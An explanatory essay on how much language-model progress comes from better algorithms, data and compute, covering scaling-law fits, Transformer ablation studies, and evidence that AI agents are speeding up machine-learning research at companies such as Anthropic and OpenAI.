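Loss tends to fall in a regular way as compute rises. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this formula to the small models they trained:

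loss = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*a*)

*C* is training compute. *E*, set at 1.9, is the loss that no model can avoid, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. The rest of the loss is avoidable, and the exponent *a* determines how fast it falls as compute grows. For a modern Transformer, *a* is 0.093, so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

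These returns are much worse than in a typical industry. With an exponent of 1/3, which is common in data on Wright's law, halving a cost would take only eight times the input. But training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, fast enough to cut avoidable loss by about 12% a year without any new ideas. The returns are also predictable. A company can train several small models and extend the curve of their results to estimate how good a large model will be before paying for it. Aircraft makers have no comparable formula for improving an airliner by spending more.

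### How an LSTM reads

The exponent depends partly on the architecture. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A simplified version of its calculation at token *t* is:

memory(*t*) = *k* · memory(*t* − 1) + *w* · *n*

output(*t*) = *r* · tanh(memory(*t*))

Here *n* is new information. The gates *k*, *w* and *r* are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the network keeps, writes and reads. The tanh function squeezes the memory into the range from −1 to 1. In practice, each of these quantities is a long list of numbers.

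The network calculates the gates from the current token and from output(*t* − 1), so it can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. A graphics processor can do thousands of multiplications at once and work on many passages side by side, but it has to process the tokens within each passage one at a time. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps.

The running memory also has a fixed size. In "The bridge that the engineers inspected after the flood was safe", the network has to retain "bridge" while it processes the seven words between it and "was". In a long document, it may have to retain a name over thousands of words.

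### How a Transformer reads

A Transformer gives each token three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token by the key of another to get a score for how relevant the second is to the first. Then it turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the values. For a whole passage, the calculation is:

attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*

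*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per token, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The product *QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. When the model processes "was", it can give "bridge" a high weight directly, no matter how many words separate them.

No score in this table depends on the output for the previous token, so a chip can calculate them all at once as one large matrix multiplication, an operation graphics processors are well suited to. During training the model already has the whole passage, so it can predict every next token at once, as long as a mask keeps each prediction from using later tokens. The model still has to run its layers in order, but a model with 50 layers needs about 50 successive stages whether the passage has 100 tokens or 1,000.

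The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. A passage of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 10,000 has 100 million. A Transformer also loses much of its advantage when it generates text, because it has to produce each token before it can calculate the next.

Parallel processing lets a chip finish the same number of operations sooner. If an LSTM used 10% of a chip's capacity and a Transformer used 40%, the Transformer would finish the same number of operations in a quarter of the time. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are based on operation counts, so they leave out this benefit.

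### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express an improvement in training methods as a compute-equivalent gain, *f*. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, the new one reaches it with *C*/*f*. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function, *f*(*C*), because it can change with the size of the training run. Suppose the old method's avoidable loss is *A* · *C*^(−*a*) and the new method's is *B* · *C*^(−*b*). The two match when:

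*B* · (*C*/*f*)^(−*b*) = *A* · *C*^(−*a*)

Solving for *f* gives:

*f*(*C*) = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*b*) · *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same for every training run. If the new method has the larger exponent (*b* > *a*), the gain grows with compute.

For the LSTM *a* is 0.067, and for the modern Transformer *b* is 0.093. When an LSTM's compute grows tenfold, a Transformer's needs to grow only 5.3-fold (10^(0.067/0.093)) to keep matching it. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's gain by 1.9, so the gain can keep growing for years after the Transformer was invented, even if no one invents anything else.

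### The estimate of 22,000-fold

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of past language models and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues report this result as a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Halving every eight months would give a larger gain over those 11 years, about 93,000-fold.

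Progress was slower in image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year.

These estimates are very uncertain, as a co-author of the 2024 paper explains in an Epoch AI newsletter article. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The statistical model also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Laboratories with more compute may have better methods, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

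A simpler approach is to choose a level of performance and see how the compute needed to reach it falls from model to model. Because there are so few models to compare, the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244-million-fold in a year.

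Ho and a partly different team returned to the question in 2025 and found a sixfold yearly gain with their main method and 10-fold and 20-fold gains with others. The article's best guess, which includes gains from post-training such as reinforcement learning, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

New algorithms alone seem unlikely to explain such rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet both are Transformers, and their designs don't look that different.

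### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain through ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much worse it gets. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of calculations instead of after it | 1.87 |
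| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the positions of words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function for transforming each layer's numbers | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the steps during training | Less than 1.05 |

Each of these changes was useful, but none halved the compute. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the team found only a 7.9-fold gain when it compared the complete modern Transformer with the LSTM.

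They explain the shortfall by comparing it to testing old car parts in a modern car. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Someone who tested each old part this way would therefore overestimate how much its replacement had contributed.

Some improvements are hard to test on small models, so the team took estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, give a gain of about 2-fold. Better datasets give perhaps 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. These bring the total gain to 76-fold, but the estimate of 22,000-fold is still 290 times larger.

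### Gains that grow with scale

To see whether scale could explain the gap, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017, the team estimated a gain of about 77-fold, close to the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

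An older Transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. The team treats this difference as negligible, but if it held over six orders of magnitude, it would nearly double the modern design's advantage.

The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake in how researchers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published rules for this division. Under their rules, a developer with 100 times as much compute would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that both should grow about equally, or roughly 10-fold each for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Later research traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020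 study.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from the correction, assuming developers followed the 2020 rules until then. The gain is only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. This may explain why nobody caught the mistake sooner. Byrnes points out that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it took a series of expensive experiments.

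Putting the gains together at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives:

| Change | Gain | Log points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 rules | 352 | 5.9 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.3 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.1 | 100% |

The total gain is 2.1-fold a year. Compounded, this is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain, and better data or many small inventions could account for the difference. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the paper extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP and got a gain of more than 20,000-fold, which seemed to close the gap.

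The revision shows how much depends on extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, and all the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. The team estimated that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a typical 2023 model, some 400 million times as much as the largest LSTM run used. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

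The LSTM may also be a weak baseline, like those that exaggerated progress in recommender systems. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve. But Gundlach's team tuned both models in the same way and dropped a standard LSTM setting that made it worse. A separate 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs. The experiments by Gundlach's team used passages of only 128 tokens, which are too short to show the Transformer's advantage with long texts.

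Despite the Transformer's large share, a rival architecture might have done as well with the same investment, as Donoho argued. But the experiments suggest that an LSTM would have needed much more computing power to match it.

### Progress compared with what?

If the gains from better algorithms grow with scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute.

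The company's progress appears rapid when measured against an LSTM. The formula for *f* can also be written in terms of the new model's compute, with an exponent of *b*/*a* − 1, or 0.39. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, each year. The team's own figure is 63% growth a year.

The company makes no progress when measured against a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token. The mixture-of-experts design remains twice as efficient as the dense Transformer from the first year onward, so the growth rate is 0%. The models and their scores are the same in both comparisons.

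Both references are valid. Comparing with the LSTM shows how much worse off the field would be without the Transformer, and comparing with the best method of a few years ago shows whether researchers have invented anything since the Transformer.

For anyone without a large budget, algorithmic progress has been much slower than the headline figures suggest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates that all the algorithmic changes together gave only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give a 32-fold gain in a decade, so hardware may have improved more than algorithms for small models. If operations per dollar rose 30% a year instead, the hardware gain would be only 14-fold, slightly less than the gain from algorithms.

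Scale also affects which inventions researchers notice. A method that works very well at 10²⁵ FLOP may look useless at 10¹⁸, and a laboratory that tests ideas only on small models will discard it. Cheap trials are therefore less of an advantage than they seem, since some of the most valuable ideas show their value only in expensive ones.

### Better data

Loss is a poor measure for judging datasets, because a model predicts text better when it resembles the training data. In September 2026, researchers instead tested models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using different combinations of the two. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was OLMo-2's recipe with UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that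 a trained classifier had filtered for useful text.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold compute-equivalent gain and the newest recipe gave 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined. Upgrading both at once gave 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they overlap, as they did in the ablations.

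The result probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, and every useless page uses up some of it. A large model can absorb more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because multiple-choice questions in everyday English don't test that kind of knowledge.

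Results at larger scales are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study with training runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The study's new dataset was about 10 times as efficient, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

Even at small scale, the low figure for model recipes leaves out an important contribution from architecture. Many changes keep training stable or fit a model into memory, which allows larger runs without making small ones more efficient. FlashAttention, for example, calculates attention in an order that moves less data around the chip. This saves time and energy but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is usually counted as 1, which means no improvement.

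Byrnes thinks the Transformer was a very large advance and that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency perhaps 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Software that makes better use of particular chips can save a lot of computing power, but the savings are limited because no chip can be more than 100% busy. Better data has no such obvious limit. Reinforcement learning, the ability to handle images, and long context windows, which let a model read more text at once, are important but hard to express as gains in efficiency.

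Byrnes checks this account against a real example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later Karpathy's program nanochat reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the fall might break down like this:

| Cause | Factor | Share of the fall in log points |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
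| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 14% |

Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, guessed these factors and chose them to multiply to 600. They show that the cost could fall 2.5-fold a year without any single cause being enormous.

### Has algorithmic progress dominated?

Kaplan (2026), by contrast, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on dividing compute, is now chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Sam McCandlish, who worked on the 2020 paper and co-founded Anthropic, agrees that better algorithms produced much of the recent gain, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese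 newspaper 自由時報.

Their main evidence is how little compute Anthropic has used. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from that level, a leading model in 2026 would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

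backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and according to a reply, Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Researchers have to guess the compute of most closed models, so if their estimates for other companies are also too high, the estimate of 4- to 5-fold growth a year is too high as well.

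Kaplan's claim and the finding that much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute cover different periods, though they seem to contradict each other. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and Kaplan is writing about the years since. Epoch AI also observed that capabilities had improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale.

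They also measure different results. Gundlach's team measures pretraining loss, which Kaplan points out doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

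In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. According to Radar Digital, progress on measures of capability didn't speed up nearly as much.

If "algorithmic progress" means every improvement other than more training compute, it includes better data and may include answers that a company collected from a larger model. The larger model's compute usually isn't counted in the smaller one's total. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed only 3% of the training compute. If the original model's compute is included, the first use doesn't reduce total compute, but every later copy does.

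Double counting can inflate the figure further. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips are busy 60% of the time. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the chips are busy only 40% of the time. Its engineers then get this back to 60%. The company might record this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the growth in its compute already includes it.

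The effect of these choices is easy to calculate if effective compute means training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. The share that belongs to algorithms is then their part of the total growth in log points:

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, compared with an LSTM) | 4.1-fold | 34% |
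| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 4.1-fold | 44% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 4.1-fold | 56% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 4.1-fold | 62% |
| 10-fold | 2-fold (hypothetical) | 77% |

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates the share at perhaps 60% or 80%, and counts spending on data separately. So Kaplan's claim is plausible for a company that has improved its methods quickly and increased its training runs slowly, but that doesn't mean algorithms dominated between 2012 and 2023.

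Even this calculation treats the two factors as independent, which they aren't if gains grow with scale. In the reconstruction, the changes up to 2023 produce a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP and a 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. On a log scale, nearly two thirds of the larger gain appears only because training runs grew. That part can reasonably be attributed to algorithms, since larger LSTMs wouldn't have achieved it, or to compute.

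A company could test how much of its recent algorithmic progress depends on using more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the test with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain without extra compute is 2.5-fold.

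Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with their methods from a few months or a year earlier. Compute grows little in that time, so scale inflates the measured gain only slightly. A comparison with an LSTM spans more than a decade of compute growth, so scale inflates the gain more. If Davidson is right, Anthropic's recent gains are mostly real improvements in method, but the companies haven't published the data that would confirm this.

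Better methods also cost compute to find. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with the claim about algorithms because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

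With the same researchers and four times the compute for experiments, progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. Some of the progress that seems to come from clever algorithms is therefore due to chips and money. Research labour, which no longer has to come from people, still contributes more than compute under the exponents assumed in this estimate.

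## AI systems that do machine learning research

AI companies use their best models to help develop the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If the next models can do more of this research, progress may speed up without more people. No AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without human help, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this possible end point, known as recursive self-improvement.

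### Feedback in other fields

Other fields have long used their own products in this way. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut very accurate screws, and engineers used such screws to build more accurate lathes. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors, and its engineers drew much of it by hand. Today's chips can have tens of billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers design them with software that runs on earlier chips.

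Lathes and computer chips help with only part of the work of producing better ones. A lathe can cut parts for a better lathe, but people have to design it. A faster chip shortens the simulations that chip designers run, but people still choose most of the design, and manufacturing the new chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars.

Machine learning research consists largely of writing programs, running them and interpreting the results, and a language model can help with nearly every step. A company that trains a better model can run thousands of copies of it almost immediately if it has enough chips. How much these copies speed up the development of the next model depends on which steps they do well.

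### Tests of research skills

Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, collects results from tests of several skills that AI research needs. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

| Task | Earlier best AI result | Later best AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a paper's results from its code and data (CORE-Bench) | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) | – |
| Compete in 75 past Kaggle contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) | – |
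| Speed up code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) | 4 times as fast after 4–8 hours |
| Fine-tune small open-weight models (PostTrainBench) | – | 25–28% (April 2026) | 51% |

The 52-fold speed-up was measured from starting code that a skilled person can make four times as fast in a day. Engineers have already tuned the code for the largest models, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. PostTrainBench is closer to real development because it compares AI agents' results with those of the developers who tuned the same models for release. The agents improved the models only about half as much as the developers did.

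Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

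Choosing a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to propose the next step, showing them only the work up to that point. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had proposed the better step. The best model's win rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The models improved, but this doesn't show that they have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. METR's staff saw much less sign of good judgment in models, and found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

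### Code, surveys and agent hours

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its value.

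A July note from METR (2026) gives Thomas Kwa's view of what the eightfold rise in code output could mean, though others at METR disagree with him. Research requires both code and other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. If neither can easily replace the other, researchers put most of the time they save on coding into the other work, so code output rises eightfold only if coding has become at least 23 times as fast. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, coding may have sped up much less.

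Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and then became 23 times as fast. If code and other work are fairly poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the researcher would produce eight times as much code but do only 1.7 times as much other work. Total research output would rise to about 2.7 times its previous level.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and considers a gain that large very unlikely.

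Such surveys are weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

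OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record, but so did the computing power available to them. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

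### From faster tasks to faster research

OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these figures. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, explains why. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Once AI models are quick, extending them to more kinds of work speeds up research much more than making them quicker still. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 60 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 6 days and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days and runs about 2.2 times as fast. Making the same part 100 times as fast would raise the speed-up only to about 2.5 times. If AI instead did 95% of the work ten times as fast, the project would run about 6.9 times as fast.

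The remaining work also takes up a larger share of people's time. The 40 unchanged days are 87% of the 46-day project, compared with 40% before.

AI progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as research labour, so 2.2 times as much labour would speed it up by a smaller factor. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 for labour and the same chips, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast (2.2^0.55). Four times as much labour would make it 2.1 times as fast.

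### The measured effect at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate.

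Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

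According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8). METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If AI's share were still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4.

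With the exponent of 0.55, a 1.7-fold effect on progress requires AI to raise effective labour to about 2.6 times that of humans alone. Few forecasters expected a 1.7-fold effect so soon. Even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland's group, made less than three months earlier, gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

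Anthropic's figures are close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 80% figure is also a judgment rather than a measurement. More reinforcement learning could explain some of the speed-up, since it works best on well-specified tasks like those METR assessed. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the earlier period already included some of the benefit.

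### When acceleration would sustain itself

A one-off doubling in speed is different from progress that keeps accelerating. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the number of chips stays fixed. Let *E* be the total research effort so far and *A* the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work the same chips can do. If:

*A* ∝ *E*^*r*

then each doubling of *E* multiplies *A* by 2^*r*. When *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency. The next doubling of *E* takes twice as much work, but the AI systems now do twice as much work a month, so it takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

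In this simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% longer | 24 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.1 months |

Acceleration would end eventually, since there must be some limit to how much useful work a chip can do.

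Nobody knows whether *r* is above 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of about 1.2.

Estimates of algorithmic progress leave similar uncertainty. If the research labour behind AI grows by 0.24 log points a year and computing for experiments by 1.41, total research input grows by 0.77 under Tadepalli's exponents. Estimates of algorithmic progress run from 2.1-fold to 10-fold a year, or 0.74 to 2.30 log points, so efficiency grows 1 to 3 times as fast as research input. If the number of chips stopped growing, only labour would add to the input, and its exponent of 0.55 would put *r* between about 0.5 and 1.7. Today's fast efficiency growth may therefore not be enough for self-sustaining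 acceleration, because much of it depends on getting more chips every year.

### Computing power as a brake

Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI, has argued that more research labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power. In his view, researchers have to test their ideas at scale, so even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results if they had too few chips.

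In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether labour can replace computing in AI research, using data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing were good substitutes in their basic analysis. They became complements when the analysis accounted for experiments near the frontier getting more expensive as AI models grow, which means a shortage of either would hold back progress. The data are not sufficient to determine which analysis is right.

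One reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that size. But this helps less when an idea's benefits appear only in the largest training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve *r*, which the paper says could very plausibly prevent self-sustaining acceleration. In the table above, halving *r* from 1.2 to 0.6 makes doubling times grow instead of shrink.

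METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's supply of chips is also still growing, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips were fixed.

### Data as a brake

Forethought is less worried about data. Software progress means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. It does expect two other problems to slow AI research.

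Companies now improve the quality of their training data by filtering human writing, hiring experts and turning real software into training tasks. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better training examples than any that exist, which will probably take more thought and computing. Reinforcement learning can already produce such examples in some areas.

The second problem is that if AI models invent a replacement for the Transformer, they may understand it poorly at first. Today's models know the Transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs. No such material will exist for the replacement until models have written enough about it to learn from.

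Forethought argues that these problems would make every step slower by about the same proportion. If successive doublings would have taken 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 9, 6.3 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. The argument fails if the proportional slowdown grows with each step, for example because each new method is harder to explain to a model than the last.

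The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a related objection in 2025, that language models don't learn on the job as a human employee does. He has since come to expect much faster progress. Forethought answers that AI systems could invent a learning method that needs far fewer examples, and that a good method works on many tasks even when a model trained with it doesn't. AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on one game would be useless at the other. This suggests that such a method would be widely useful, but it isn't evidence that AI will find one soon.

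### Organisation and judgment

Nathan Lambert thinks AI will improve itself, but with growing losses. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, and company leaders will still decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars.

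Lambert also doubts that optimising one score at a time produces a good general model. In an earlier article, Lambert cites Tülu 3, an open project in which a small set of instruction-following examples unexpectedly also improved the model's mathematics. An agent told to raise the mathematics score might never have tried them.

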